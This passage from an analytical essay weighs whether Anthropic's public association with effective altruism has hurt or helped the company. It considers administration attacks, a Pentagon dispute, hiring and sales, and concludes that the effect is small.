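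Within about ten weeks of the administration starting to attack effective altruism by name, Anthropic had joined the White House accord, the chip rule had come out and the candidates had won. This period is the best test of the label's effect by itself. If officials meant the attacks to isolate Anthropic, they had little visible success. But a label can do damage that outsiders don't see, for example when a Republican senator decides not to take a meeting.

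### Net cost, net benefit or no measurable effect

People who think the association has hurt Anthropic on balance can argue that it has reduced the company's influence. Officials can use the label to dismiss a warning about AI without answering it, or to make a contract dispute sound like a clash with a sect. Hegseth used it that way while announcing a punishment that is still partly in force. They can also argue that Anthropic's founders would have signed the Pentagon's terms without the movement's ideas, so all the losses from the dispute should be attributed to the association. But this treats harm from the founders' beliefs as harm from their reputation, and a company that refused the Pentagon for other reasons would have faced much the same punishment.

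The case for a net benefit starts with staff and trust. Effective altruists wanted to work at Anthropic when it was small, and businesses like a supplier that seems careful. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk was for years an easy way for Anthropic to set itself apart from OpenAI. The rush to download Claude in February suggests that the public will sometimes reward a company for refusing something. But most of these benefits came from the safety stance and the refusal, and hardly any of the people who downloaded the app can have done so because they admired effective altruism.

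The third view, that the label has had no measurable effect, is the most convincing of the three for sales. Few customers knew of the connection, Anthropic's market share rose during effective altruism's worst years, and product quality is enough to explain the growth. The evidence is too crude to show that the effect was zero, but a label that 1–2% of the public recognised is unlikely to have changed sales by billions of dollars, unless that group included a great many corporate buyers.

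The effective altruism label probably helped Anthropic attract staff a little when it was small, but it can't matter much now that the company has 5,300 employees. The label has probably reduced Anthropic's influence since 2025, but only slightly compared with the quarrel with the Pentagon and Anthropic's reputation as a Democratic company.
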